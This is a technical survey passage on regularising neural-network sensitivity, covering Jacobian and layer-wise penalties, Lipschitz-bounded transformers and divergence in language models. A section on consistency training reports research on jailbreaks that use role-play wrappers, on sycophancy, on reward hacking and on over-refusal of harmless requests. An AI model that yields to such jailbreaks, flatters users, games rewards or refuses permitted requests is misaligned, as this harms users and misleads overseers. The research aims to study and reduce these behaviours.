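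Dividing all the scores by 30 would also cut the norm thirtyfold without changing any decision or certified radius, so the fall in the norm does not show that the network became thirty times more robust. Better evidence is that decision boundaries moved away from the digits in the slices of input space that Hoffman and colleagues plotted, and that the network better resisted both random noise and deliberate attacks.

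### Why input noise acts like a penalty

Adding a little random noise to each training input, while keeping its label, has nearly the same effect. Take a network with one output, a squared-error loss and noise ε whose entries are independent with mean zero and variance σ². Let r = f(x) − y be the error on the clean input, g the gradient of f with respect to x, and H the matrix of its second derivatives. For small noise,

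f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + g · ε + ½ εᵀHε

Subtracting y and squaring gives, up to second order in ε,

r² + 2r (g · ε) + (g · ε)² + r εᵀHε

Now average over the noise. The second term vanishes because ε has mean zero. In the third, products of different entries of ε average to zero and each square averages to σ², which leaves σ²‖g‖². The fourth becomes σ² r tr(H), where tr(H) is the sum of the diagonal entries of H. The expected loss is therefore

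r² + σ²‖g‖² + σ² r tr(H)

With several outputs, the middle term becomes σ²‖J‖². Noise thus works like a Jacobian penalty with β = 2σ², plus a term that depends on curvature. Bishop argued in 1995 that the curvature term drops out near the best solution, where the network predicts the average target for each input and the errors r cancel. Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025), in *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, accordingly cite the equivalence as one that holds under certain conditions, and mention later work that links noise to the second derivatives instead. (They also analyse a "Jacobian penalty", but theirs concerns derivatives with respect to the weights, which is a different quantity.)

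For example, let f(x) = x² at x = 1, with σ = 0.1. If the target is 1, the error is zero and the exact expected loss is 0.0403, compared with 0.04 from the penalty alone. If the target is 0, the exact expected loss is 1.0603, while the squared error plus the penalty is 1.04. The curvature term, 0.01 × 1 × 2 = 0.02, accounts for nearly all of the difference. The penalty therefore approximates the effect of noise best late in training, once the errors are small.

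With cross-entropy loss, the same expansion weights the sensitivity of the scores by how uncertain the network is. For two classes, the weight is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, and it falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Training with small noise therefore has little effect on examples that the network already classifies confidently, whereas a penalty on the sensitivity of the scores still affects them.

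Comparing the noisy output with the network's clean output instead of the target removes both r and the curvature term from the calculation. *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning* (2024) uses this to estimate the penalty as the average of ‖f(x + ε) − f(x)‖² divided by σ², which requires only two runs of the network and ordinary backpropagation.

### From double backpropagation to layer-wise penalties

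Drucker and Le Cun introduced double backpropagation in 1992 to penalise the input gradient of the loss rather than the Jacobian J of the scores. For cross-entropy, that gradient is Jᵀ(p − t), where p holds the predicted probabilities and t has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. This gradient shrinks as the network becomes confident in the correct class, even if J stays large. Contractive autoencoders, introduced in 2011, applied a Jacobian penalty to the part of the network that compresses an input into a short code, so that small changes in the input would change the code little. The random-projection methods later made the Jacobian penalty practical to compute for classifiers with many outputs.

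Most of this work treats the network as a single map, but two penalties from 2026 act on its internal layers. *Layer-Wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (Martnishn and Anderson, 2026) computes the Jacobian from the input to every hidden layer and sums the squared norms of these Jacobians. If S is the Jacobian up to one layer, the Jacobian up to the next is DWS, where W is the next layer's weights and D its activation slopes, so the forward pass can update S as it goes. Martnishn and Anderson call the penalty DREG and mostly combine it with activations that are cubic polynomials with trainable coefficients.

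They trained networks of four sizes on MNIST, three times each. The table shows results for their largest ReLU networks, with hidden layers of 512 and 256 units. The last three columns describe the length of the input gradient.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 97.97 | 0.102 | 3.63 | 8.35 |
| Penalty on the input gradient only | 97.88 | 0.108 | 3.76 | 9.06 |
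| DREG | 97.24 | 0.082 | 1.68 | 2.97 |
| Spectral normalisation | 95.90 | 0.082 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

DREG halved the 99th percentile of sensitivity and reduced accuracy by 0.7 points. It lowered that percentile in all 24 paired comparisons across sizes, activations and runs. In this network it also raised the 95th percentile from 0.17 to 0.50, so it spread the sensitivity over more inputs. The penalty on the input gradient had no visible effect, but its weight was probably too small for a fair comparison, since other groups have obtained large effects from penalising input derivatives.

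Their other tests provide less evidence about the penalty itself. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and similar damage, a final block with polynomial activations and DREG averaged 63.8% accuracy, against 61.5% for a standard block of the same size. It gained 5.8 points on one type of noise and lost 0.3 on pixelated images. Under an attack that could change every pixel by 8/255, it gained 1.0 point. But the two blocks also have different activations, so the gains may not come from DREG. On a task of predicting star ratings from reviews, the polynomial network reached 70.2%, but the earlier systems it was compared with used different features.

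Martnishn and Anderson say that computing S takes as much computation as one forward pass, but elsewhere in the same work they say it takes as much as d forward passes for an input with d entries. The second figure is right, because S has one column per input entry and each layer has to multiply all of them. For an MNIST digit, d is 784.

*DREG* (Martnishn, 2026) replaces this with a penalty of the same name that takes much less computation. It leaves out S and penalizes only each layer's own Jacobian, DW, by summing each unit's squared activation slope times the squared length of its weight vector. It needs a few lines of code and no second backward pass, but it also penalizes stretching that a later layer would undo.

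Martnishn tested a layer-wise penalty in 960 training runs, combining four activations, six ways of regularising, eight datasets and five random seeds. Average accuracy was 76.70% with the penalty, 76.55% with dropout, 76.43% with spectral normalisation and 76.27% with no regularisation. The penalty's advantage over no regularisation is statistically significant, but its advantages over dropout and spectral normalisation are not. The largest gain, 1.3 points over the average of the other methods, came on a set of 3,500 digits, 40% of them with wrong labels. These accuracy figures show that the penalty is a harmless and slightly useful regulariser, but they don't measure how much it reduces the response to perturbed inputs.

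### Why zero is the wrong target

All the penalties so far are smallest when the Jacobian is zero, which means the network ignores its input. The task loss counteracts this, and β sets the balance between the two. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when the penalty is too strong. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and computes an affine function Jx + b in each. When J is close to zero, the output is close to the offset b, which weight decay keeps small. The network is then nearly constant in each region, and its accuracy collapses.

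They also show that the direction of the Jacobian matters as much as its size. Within one linear region, let w be the difference between the Jacobian rows of the correct class and a rival. If the offsets are equal, the distance from x to the boundary between the two classes is w · x / ‖w‖. For x = (3, 4), w = (0.6, 0.8) gives a distance of 5, and w = (1, 0) gives 3. Both vectors have length 1, so a penalty on the norm is the same for both, although the first classifier is more robust. The distance is largest when w is parallel to x.

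Walker and colleagues prove that a network reaches this arrangement if it minimises the loss under a limit on the size of J and b at each training point. The proof requires data so sparse that the network can fit each example independently. In their experiments, adding more altered copies of the training digits made the Jacobian line up less with those digits. The result therefore explains why a limit on size can also produce a good direction, but mainly when there are few examples relative to the network's capacity.

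### Penalties that aim at a value

Sometimes theory supplies a better target than zero. A Wasserstein GAN is an image generator trained against a second network, the critic, which has to give real images a higher average score than generated ones while being 1-Lipschitz. The best possible critic has a gradient of length exactly 1 along the lines that join matched real and generated images. Gulrajani and colleagues therefore proposed in 2017 to add the penalty

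10 × (‖∇D(x)‖ − 1)²

to the loss, where D is the critic and x a random point on a line between a real and a generated image. A gradient of length 0.5 costs as much as one of length 1.5. Spectral normalisation of the same network only sets an upper limit, and the critic may fall well short of it. The penalty pushes the slope up to its target as well as down, although only at the sampled points and only for a single output.

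Another option is to set a minimum sensitivity. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* that too little sensitivity can cause problems for robots. They trained networks to predict a robot's next observation from its current observation and a control command. The training data contained no collisions, so near obstacles it included only the few commands that were safe there. The networks learned to respond weakly to steering in those places and predicted that an unsafe turn would lead to much the same situation as a safe one, so a detector for unfamiliar situations raised no alarm.

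Suppose the true next state changes by at least 1 unit per unit of steering, the network's prediction changes by at most 0.2 per unit, and the prediction is off by 0.05 at the demonstrated command. At a command 0.5 away, the error is at least 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) − 0.05 = 0.35, yet the predicted state has moved by at most 0.1. Yu and colleagues counter this weak response with a penalty of max(0, g − ‖J‖²), where J is the Jacobian of the prediction with respect to the command. The penalty is zero once ‖J‖² reaches the floor g. They apply it only where training data are dense, because a steep response elsewhere would amplify errors.

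They then gave a random controller a safety filter that rejects commands with unfamiliar predicted outcomes. With their best detector, the share of safe runs rose from 91% to 96% in 200 simulated trials, and from 90% to 100% in 50 trials on a real robot. With a weaker detector, the share on the real robot rose from 15% to 75%. The floor only ensures that the prediction responds to the command, but the response may still be in the wrong direction.

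The most precise target is the true derivative, when it is known. Czarnecki et al. (2017) proposed Sobolev training, which adds the squared difference between the network's derivatives and the true ones to the loss. Photographs and text come without true derivatives, but simulators and physical models often supply them. *LACE-S* (Cho, Ko and Zhu, 2026) uses Sobolev training to divide a power grid's carbon emissions among its consumers. Nobody can measure a consumer's fair share, but a model of the electricity market gives the marginal emissions, which are how much total emissions rise when one consumer uses slightly more power. In a small example with one dirty and one clean generator, marginal emissions are 1 tonne per megawatt-hour until a power line is full and 0 afterwards.

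The network outputs an emission factor for each consumer. The loss compares the derivatives of the implied total emissions with the known marginal values, and a further term makes the consumers' shares add up to the actual total. On a standard test grid with 20 consumers, moving flexible demand towards places with low factors cut emissions by 0.10%, compared with 0.13% under perfect knowledge. Using three existing measures instead raised emissions by 0.05% to 0.13%. The effects are small but differ in sign, and the main comparison covers a single pattern of demand on a small grid.

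Matching derivatives was slow. One pass through 45,000 examples took 76 seconds on a laptop's graphics processor for a network of only 3,200 weights. Training on all the terms at once could also be unstable, so Cho and colleagues first fitted the average emissions, then added the derivative loss, and finally added penalties that limit which consumers may influence each other's factors.

### Sensitivity at the decision boundary

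How sensitive a classifier should be depends on the input. Storm and colleagues found ridges of large finite-time exponents along decision boundaries, and the data largely determine the height of these ridges. If the output must change from −1 to +1 between neighbouring inputs 0.1 apart, a perturbation has to grow at least 20-fold somewhere between them. This corresponds to an exponent of (ln 20)/10 ≈ 0.30 in a network of 10 layers and 0.15 in one of 20 layers. Consistent with this, Storm and colleagues observed that the exponent at the boundary, multiplied by the number of layers, approached a constant that did not depend on layer width.

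In another experiment, an attack gradually turned an image of a 9 into a 4. The exponent was small at first, rose as the image approached the boundary and fell again beyond it. The network stretched perturbations most in a direction similar to that of the attack. A penalty on sensitivity at the training digits is thus compatible with good classification, since most of the digits lie where the exponent is small and the output can still change steeply between the clusters.

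Kuehn and Wöhrer tried to lower these ridges directly. They worked with neural ODEs, which describe the state x of the network by a differential equation:

dx/dt = f(θ(t), x)

Here θ(t) denotes the weights at time t. The input is the state at time 0, and a final linear layer predicts the class from the state at time T. A computer solves the equation in small steps, each of which adds a multiple of f to the state. A residual network does the same with a step size of 1.

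Their penalty is the average over the training points of max(λ, 0.05), where λ is the largest exponent from time 0 to a chosen time T₁. Exponents below 0.05 add only a constant, so the penalty does not push them lower. With T₁ = 2, perturbations can grow by a factor of e^0.1, or about 11%, by time T₁ without increasing the penalty.

Applying the penalty to the whole interval, from 0 to 10, hardly changed the predictions. The exponents fell almost everywhere, but the final layer, which the penalty does not cover, stretched the shorter trajectories back out. Any penalty that covers only part of a network leaves the rest free to compensate in this way. Penalizing only the early window worked better because most of the class separation happens there. With T₁ = 2 in one network and T₁ = 6 in another, the band of uncertain predictions around the boundary widened, the ridge faded, and both networks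 still separated the classes.

Penalising only the early window also saves computation. Training has to backpropagate twice through the penalised interval, and Kuehn and Wöhrer estimate that the computation grows with the square of the interval's length. On that estimate, T₁ = 2 takes 4% as much computation as the full interval, and T₁ = 6 takes 36%.

Their evidence for robustness consists of plots, and they report no accuracy under attack. A wider uncertain band means fewer confident mistakes near the boundary and may make attacks easier to detect, but it need not move the boundary away from the data. They run all their experiments on 4,000 points in the plane, arranged in two interlocking crescents, and leave images for future work. In higher dimensions they expect to need several of the largest exponents, which would add computation.

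### Between the training points

The main objection to these penalties is that they guarantee nothing at inputs that training did not sample. Suppose the only training point is x = 1, with the label +1, and the network computes f(x) = tanh(50(x − 0.8)). At the training point the output is almost exactly 1 and the slope is about 0.0000004, so both the task loss and the penalty are practically zero. Yet the output changes sign at 0.8, so a perturbation of slightly more than 0.2 changes the predicted label. Making the transition steeper lowers the penalty even further.

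A similar effect may contribute to the results of Martnishn and Anderson. For polynomial networks with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, DREG lowered the mean input gradient from 0.135 to 0.092, but the largest rose from 12.5 to 19.7. They state a bound on the Lipschitz constant as a product of limits on each layer's Jacobian. The bound holds only if the Jacobians stay within these limits at every input, and training enforces the limits at most at the training examples. Over all inputs, a network with cubic activations generally has no finite Lipschitz constant, because the slope of a cubic grows without limit.

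Adversarial training deals with part of this problem by using perturbations of finite size. For each training example, it searches for the perturbation δ, no longer than a chosen ε, that raises the loss most, and then updates the weights to lower the loss at x + δ. If ε is very small, the loss is nearly linear over the whole search region, and its largest value is

loss(x) + ε‖∇loss(x)‖

where the gradient is with respect to the input. Adversarial training then amounts to a penalty on the length of the loss gradient, close to what Drucker and Le Cun used. For larger ε the two part ways. In the example above, a search with ε = 0.25 can reach inputs below 0.8, where the classifier is wrong, and training then has to move the boundary. A penalty at x = 1 would never detect the problem.

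This helps only if the search works well. The search usually follows the gradient of the loss, which in the example is almost zero at the starting point. Practical attacks therefore take steps of a fixed length, regardless of the gradient's size, and often start from a random point nearby. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass, so training against a ten-step attack takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training, compared with 1.3 to 2 times for the random-projection penalty.

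Adversarial training takes more computation but gives much more robustness. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Chiron and colleagues, it raised accuracy under attack by about 60 percentage points over ordinary training. DREG's gain of 1.0 point was measured under a different attack, so the two are not directly comparable, but no gain in the 2026 work on layer-wise penalties comes close to 60 points. Adversarial training still gives no certificate of robustness, and its objective does not limit how steep the network is just beyond ε.

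## Controlling sensitivity in transformers and language models

Most language models are transformers, which alternate feed-forward and attention blocks. A feed-forward block processes each token separately and works like the layers described so far. An attention block makes each token's state depend on the states of other tokens. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, so limits on the weight matrices alone cannot bound a transformer's sensitivity.

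### Why standard attention has no Lipschitz constant

A transformer first replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding, which the blocks then update. In an attention block, weight matrices turn each token's state into a query, a key and a value. The output at a token with query q is a weighted average of the values:

p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …, where pⱼ is proportional to exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

Here kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value of token j, d is the number of entries in a key, and the weights pⱼ add up to 1. This conversion of scores into weights is called softmax.

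Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in 2021 that the sensitivity of standard dot-product attention to its input has no upper bound. For example, suppose two tokens have states a and b, each a single number, and each token's query, key and value equal its state. At a = 0, both attention weights for the first token are 1/2, and the derivative of its output with respect to a is 1/2 + b²/4. This is 1.5 for b = 2, 25.5 for b = 10 and 2,500.5 for b = 100, and it grows without bound as b increases.

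The term b²/4 is the variance of the two values, 0 and b, under equal weights. Changing the query shifts weight from one token to another, which changes the output a lot when the tokens' values are far apart. Each score is a product of two states, so its sensitivity to one state grows with the size of the other. Softmax is not the source of this growth, since its Jacobian has a spectral norm of at most 1/2.

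Longer inputs make attention more sensitive too. Jaca and colleagues perturbed all the tokens of a prompt together and estimated attention's largest growth factor in their 1.5-billion-parameter model. This factor exceeded 1 in every layer and grew roughly as the square root of the number of tokens.

Transformers usually rescale each token's state to a standard length before each block, which keeps the attention scores bounded. But this layer normalisation, in its pure form, has no finite Lipschitz constant. It divides by the length of the state, so if a state has a hundredth of the standard length, normalisation magnifies most perturbations of it a hundredfold. Residual connections also loosen the bound, because a layer that computes x + block(x) can double a perturbation even if the block is 1-Lipschitz. The bound for 12 such layers is 2¹² = 4,096.

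### Training with an enforced bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, changed each of these parts. They removed layer normalisation. They divided the attention scores by d instead of √d, which makes attention 1-Lipschitz for inputs of standard length, and scaled the result by 1/3 because each state enters three times, as query, key and value. For a network with N layers, the residual layer became the weighted average

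(1 − 1/N) x + (1/N) block(x)

which is 1-Lipschitz whenever the block is. They also divided the activation function by its steepest slope, 1.1289.

Newhouse and colleagues limited the singular values of the weight matrices after every training step. They used spectral capping, which mainly lowers the large singular values, whereas spectral normalisation divides the whole matrix by one number and so shrinks the small ones too. Spectral capping replaces each singular value s by s − αs³ and then applies s + αs³ to the result, which takes a few matrix multiplications. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 becomes 0.973, while 0.2 stays at 0.200. The method suits the optimiser Muon because Muon's updates have a known spectral norm, which limits how much one update can increase the singular values. The cap only has to undo the largest possible increase, and Newhouse and colleagues prove that some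 α always achieves this. In a sweep of 2,400 small networks, Muon reached a lower loss at a lower Lipschitz bound than the more common optimiser AdamW.

They compute the bound layer by layer. The first pass finds the greatest length that the states can reach, because attention's constant depends on it. The second pass tracks the bound L itself. After a layer whose block has the bound B, it becomes

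(1 − 1/N) L + (1/N) L B

L does not grow if B is 1 everywhere, but if B is 1,000 in a network with N = 12, L grows 84-fold per layer and exceeds 10²³ after 12 layers. All these bounds measure a change by the root mean square of its entries at the token where that value is largest, so they are not comparable with the Euclidean certificates for image classifiers.

A small transformer with a bound below 2 reached 60% validation accuracy on Shakespeare's works. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger public baseline that may have been poorly tuned. The small transformer predicts one character at a time. Newhouse and colleagues also trained transformers with 145 million parameters on the much harder task of predicting whole tokens of internet text. In the table, the weight limit is the largest norm allowed for each weight matrix, and the last column gives the largest internal value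 found in a batch of text.

| Weight limit | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens (billions) | Accuracy (%) | Loss | Largest internal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none, standard baseline | none | 0.7 | 39.4 | 3.28 | 148,480 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 | 21.2 | 5.05 | 14 |
| 8, spectral capping | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 | 36.5 | 3.57 | 292 |
| 8, spectral normalisation | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 | 36.2 | 3.58 | 103 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 | 39.5 | 3.28 | 160 |

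Guessing uniformly among 156 tokens gives a loss of 5.05, and guessing uniformly among 27 gives a loss of 3.28. The model with a bound of 10 has therefore learned something about the text, but it is a poor language model.

### What a bound of 10²⁶⁴ is worth

This bound gives no useful guarantee against perturbations. It ensures that the output changes by less than 1 only if the perturbation is smaller than 10⁻²⁶⁴, while the smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵. The bound also does not rank models reliably. In the table, the model with a bound of 10¹¹⁰ has larger internal values than the one with a bound of 10¹³⁴.

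Measured growth is far smaller. Farid estimated the largest growth factor through all 12 layers of Pythia-160M, an ordinary transformer of similar size. At the end of training, the exponent was 0.58 per layer, or a factor of about 1,000 for the whole network. The models and the ways of measuring length differ, and Farid used only eight short prompts, which cannot reveal the worst case, but these factors are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 250 orders of magnitude. Most of the gap probably comes from multiplying worst cases that never occur together.

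The constraint helped more with training stability. When Newhouse and colleagues removed layer normalisation and the other usual safeguards without limiting the weights, training diverged. With the limits, training was stable, and the internal values stayed about a thousand times smaller than in the baseline. The constraint can therefore replace the usual safeguards. However, the baseline, which kept them, also trained stably and needed only a quarter of the tokens to reach the same loss.

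Newhouse and colleagues hypothesise that a Lipschitz constraint would also prevent the sudden jumps in loss that occur in much larger training runs, but they did not test this. Moonshot AI has used a narrower restriction on a trillion-parameter model. Its optimiser, MuonClip, limits the query and key weights so that attention scores cannot explode, but it does not bound the sensitivity of the whole network.

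### What a bounded transformer can represent

The poor accuracy at a bound of 10 might reflect a limit on what such networks can represent, or only a difficulty in training them. Furuya and colleagues studied representation, using a different attention layer:

x − η (p₁Ay₁ + p₂Ay₂ + …), where pⱼ is proportional to exp(x · Ayⱼ)

Here x is the query token, the yⱼ are the context tokens, A is a weight matrix and η is a step size. The sum in brackets is the gradient of a convex function of x, so the layer takes one step of gradient descent on that function. Its Jacobian with respect to x is I − ηC, where C is the covariance matrix of the vectors Ayⱼ under the weights pⱼ. The eigenvalues of C lie between 0 and maxⱼ ‖Ayⱼ‖². If η is at most 2 / maxⱼ ‖Ayⱼ‖², every eigenvalue of I − ηC lies between −1 and 1, and the layer cannot amplify a perturbation of x. This works only if the tokens stay in a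 bounded region and the same matrix A produces both keys and values.

Furuya and colleagues prove that transformers built from such layers can approximate, on a bounded region, any single-output function that is 1-Lipschitz in the query and Lipschitz in the context. The result holds for any number of tokens. It suggests that a small bound on sensitivity to the query is not an obstacle in itself, although it does not show that gradient descent would find a good network.

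The condition on the context is more restrictive for language. It treats the context as a distribution of tokens and measures a change by the average distance that the tokens have to move. If one token out of 100 moves by a distance of 1, the distribution moves by 0.01, so a function with context constant C can change its output by at most C/100. A single "not" can reverse the right answer even in a long text, but with a fixed C, the function cannot change its output enough to reflect this once the text is long enough.

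### What counts as a small change to a text

Text is discrete, so a word cannot be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. Researchers can add a tiny vector to a prompt's embeddings and use measures based on derivatives, but no user can type the resulting input. Real edits change the embeddings much more. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the model that Jones studied most closely, the two most distant token embeddings are 1.21 apart, whereas Jaca and colleagues perturbed the whole prompt of a related model by at most 0.0005. A Jacobian at one prompt may therefore predict little about the effect of replacing a word.

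A paraphrase usually has a different number of tokens from the original, so there is no vector of differences between them. Sensitivity to paraphrasing therefore has to mean how often, or how much, the model's answers change between prompts with the same meaning. Differences in wording can also disappear when a model's output is fed back to it as input. Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model that repeatedly paraphrased its own text ended up alternating between two versions, even with random sampling.

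A third type of change adds an irrelevant cue without altering the request. For example, a user may mention a wrong answer before asking a question. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) measures the effect in five models as the probability that the model picks the suggested answer with the cue, minus the probability without it. If a model picks a wrong option 35% of the time after the user suggests it and 10% of the time otherwise, the cue accounts for 25 percentage points, and the other 10 are errors it would make anyway.

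In each case, a person has to decide which changes to the input should not affect the answer. Adding "I think it's B" to a factual question should not change the answer, but adding "in French" should. Training on examples can teach a model this distinction, which a bound on distances between embeddings cannot express.

### Training for consistent answers

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a prompt containing an irrelevant cue as it would if the cue were absent. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied it to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion even when it is wrong, and to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to fulfil a harmful request it would normally refuse, for instance by wrapping the request in a role-playing game.

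They compared two methods. Bias-augmented consistency training, which Chua and colleagues introduced earlier, records the model's own response to the clean prompt and then trains the model to give that response to the prompt with the cue. Activation consistency training, their new method, compares internal states instead. Its loss is the average, over layers and tokens, of

‖h(prompt with cue) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

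where h is the state of the model in training and h₀ is the state of the original model, which stays fixed. The loss covers only the tokens at the end that both prompts share, because those can be matched one to one. It works much like the penalty that compares a network's outputs with and without noise, except that the perturbation is now a piece of text. The fixed target also prevents collapse, since a model that ignored its whole input would be far from h₀.

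Before any training, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea by copying the states from the clean prompt into the model while it read the prompt with the cue. This raised the rate at which Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, avoided the suggested wrong answer from 49% to 86%. Copying the states of only one layer raised it to 65%. Activation training raised it to 64%, about 40% of the improvement from copying all the states.

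The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally across the models tested, and neither harmed accuracy on ordinary questions. Their results on jailbreaks differed more. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, training on responses cut the success rate of jailbreaks on one test set from 67.8% to 2.9%. Averaged over two test sets, the rate was 5.7% after training on responses and 38.1% after training on activations. But training on responses also made the model refuse more harmless requests. It answered 75.5% of requests that look harmful but are not, compared with 88.3% after training on activations. The test had only 191 such requests, all chosen to be difficult, so these figures do not show how often the model would refuse requests in everyday use. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests to the training data would fix the problem, but they did not test this.

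Training on responses made a smaller model's responses to paired prompts more alike but moved its internal states for those prompts further apart. Training on activations hardly lowered the loss on responses. A network can therefore become less sensitive at its output while becoming more sensitive in its internal states, just as a later layer can undo the effect of a penalty on earlier layers.

The method assumes that the model already responds well to the clean prompt. For the jailbreak data, Irpan and colleagues kept only cases where the model refused the plain request and answered the disguised one, leaving between 830 and 1,330 examples. They warn that without such a filter, training could make a model consistently unsafe.

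*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that methods using consistency to select and filter training labels reliably reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task, but increased sycophancy. To explain the difference, the study compared the labels that an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model gave to identical prompts. The two models disagreed about ten times as much on reward hacking as on sycophancy. Selecting consistent labels would then remove reward hacking, which is erratic, and keep sycophancy, which is habitual. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of two models.

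Sycophancy fell in one study and rose in the other, probably because they used different references. Irpan and colleagues used the model's answer to a prompt without the user's opinion as the target, which gave them an example of the behaviour they wanted. The other study relied on agreement among the model's own labels, which doesn't provide such an example.

### Divergence over layers

Several groups have measured how perturbations change through the layers of trained language models. Jaca and colleagues perturbed one token and tracked the resulting difference from layer to layer. It grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle and shrank in the last ones. Its size in the middle layers was almost exactly proportional to its size at the start, so a Jacobian describes this stage well. The proportionality broke down for perturbations below about 0.0005, because rounding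 in 16-bit arithmetic hid them. A second model with 3.8 billion parameters behaved the same way.

Farid's exponents for the whole network are positive. In the 12-layer Pythia-160M, the exponent rose from 0.45 to 0.58 per layer during training. The final exponent of Pythia-70M was about twice as large, but that model has only 6 layers, so the total growth in the worst direction is similar in both, roughly 1,000-fold. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) reports much smaller exponents, near zero with a maximum of about 0.1, for accurate image models that use self-attention, and similar values for a language task.

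*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) found that the eigenvalues of each layer's average Jacobian in Llama 3.1 8B were widely spread in the early layers, contracted in the middle and spread out again towards the end. These eigenvalues don't show how much a layer can amplify a perturbation, because they describe the effect of applying the same matrix repeatedly, and each transformer layer has a different matrix. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has only the eigenvalue 0.5, yet it stretches some perturbations about tenfold in one step.

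Averaging Jacobians can also mislead. Rotations by 90 degrees to the left and to the right both preserve length, but their average is zero. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) make this point in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* about a method for interpreting language models that relies on average Jacobians. They show that the singular values of the average differ from those of individual Jacobians in four open models. The average keeps directions that respond the same way across contexts and cancels the others, so it cannot give the growth rate for a particular prompt.

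### Divergence over generated text

In November 2026 Farid wrote that the exponent for generation "has not been measured for language models". Farid's summary table lists the divergence of nearby generations as measured, citing Jaca and colleagues and Jones. This does not contradict the quotation, because those studies either measured how texts diverge without getting a reliable exponent, or measured an exponent for a modified form of generation.

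Part of the difficulty is defining a Lyapunov exponent for a model that generates text. If the model always chooses the most probable token, a small enough perturbation of the prompt's embeddings changes no token in a run of fixed length, unless two tokens tie exactly. The derivative then describes only how the model's states respond while the text stays the same. A larger perturbation can change a token, which makes the response jump. The estimated rate of divergence therefore depends on the size of the perturbation, but a Lyapunov exponent must not. If the model samples tokens at random, two runs can differ even from identical starts unless they share the same random numbers.

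Ostrow and colleagues avoid the jump by keeping the text fixed. They take the derivative of the final state at a later token with respect to the state of an earlier token, and define one exponent for growth over layers and another for growth or decay over token positions. They test the theory on small models trained on artificial sequences.

Jaca and colleagues studied the jump by limiting how far back attention could reach. When each token could attend only to itself, the perturbation could not spread, so the texts never diverged. With very short windows, they diverged almost immediately. With intermediate windows, identical tokens filled the window and the perturbed prompt fell outside it, so the texts again stayed the same. With long windows, the prompt stayed within reach, and the texts diverged consistently but later. This is good evidence that attention carries the perturbation forward.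 However, the perturbations had a length of 0.0001, below the level at which rounding hid the differences between layers, so rounding errors may have influenced when the texts diverged.

Repetition also complicates long runs. In Farid's experiments, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M fell into a repeating loop for 37 of 40 prompts when they always chose the most probable token, so an exponent for a very long run would mostly describe the repetition. Farid suggests computing the full set of exponents in models the size of GPT-2, which would show how fast early errors compound as a model builds on its own text.

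Jones did obtain exponents, by feeding back the average embedding of the next token instead of choosing one. The Jacobian of one step is

(1/T) × C × J

where J is the Jacobian of the network, C is the covariance of the token embeddings under the predicted probabilities, and T is the temperature, a number that divides the scores before softmax. A high T makes the probabilities more even. As in attention, the response is large when softmax divides its weight between distant vectors. If one token has nearly all the probability, C is close to zero and perturbations die out. If T is very high, the factor 1/T shrinks them.

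In four long temperature sweeps, chaos appeared between about 0.6 and 1.9, with periodic stretches in that range. Adding a fixed vector to the model's internal states could also cause chaos, mostly by making several next tokens compete. Jones found positive Lyapunov exponents in three families of models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Changing the temperature or adding a vector can therefore change the divergence rate without further training.

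These measurements also show how loose worst-case bounds are for generation. Jones proves that perturbations must die out above a certain temperature, but that threshold is estimated to be at least 2,700, over a thousand times the highest temperature at which chaos occurred in the sweeps. In the chaotic settings of one scan, the median exponent was 0.30 per step, which means perturbations grew by 35% per step. Averaging the logarithm of each step's spectral norm gave a bound of 2.98, which would allow 20-fold growth per step. Multiplying the Jacobians of 32 successive steps before taking the norm brought the bound to within about 0.04 of the true rate.

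A positive rate also makes runs hard to reproduce. A computer often processes several requests together, and regrouping them changes only the rounding errors. In the smallest model, regrouping altered the text of 173 of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 of 192 periodic ones, even with 64-bit arithmetic.

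## Guaranteeing a chosen rate of convergence

The divergence rates of language models are by-products of training. Designers of controllers, or of models that estimate a machine's state from its sensors, may instead want to choose in advance how fast the model recovers from a perturbation. Some recurrent and continuous-time models can guarantee the chosen rate for every input.

The simplest way to guarantee a rate of convergence is to constrain the Lipschitz constant of a single time step, for example by capping the norm of the recurrent weights. If the map from one state to the next has a Lipschitz constant of 0.9, any two trajectories with the same inputs get at least 10% closer at every step, so after 20 steps their distance is at most about 12% of its original value. The largest Lyapunov exponent is therefore at most ln 0.9 ≈ −0.105 per step. If the inputs also differ, and this moves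 the next state by at most 0.01 at each step, the upper bound on the distance approaches 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1.

### Measuring distance with a metric

This constraint is stricter than convergence requires. The matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) can stretch a perturbation tenfold in one step, but over ten steps it shrinks every perturbation to at most 20% of its original size. If we measure distance so that a change in the second coordinate counts 100 times as much as one in the first, the same matrix shrinks every perturbation to at most about 55% of its length at each step.

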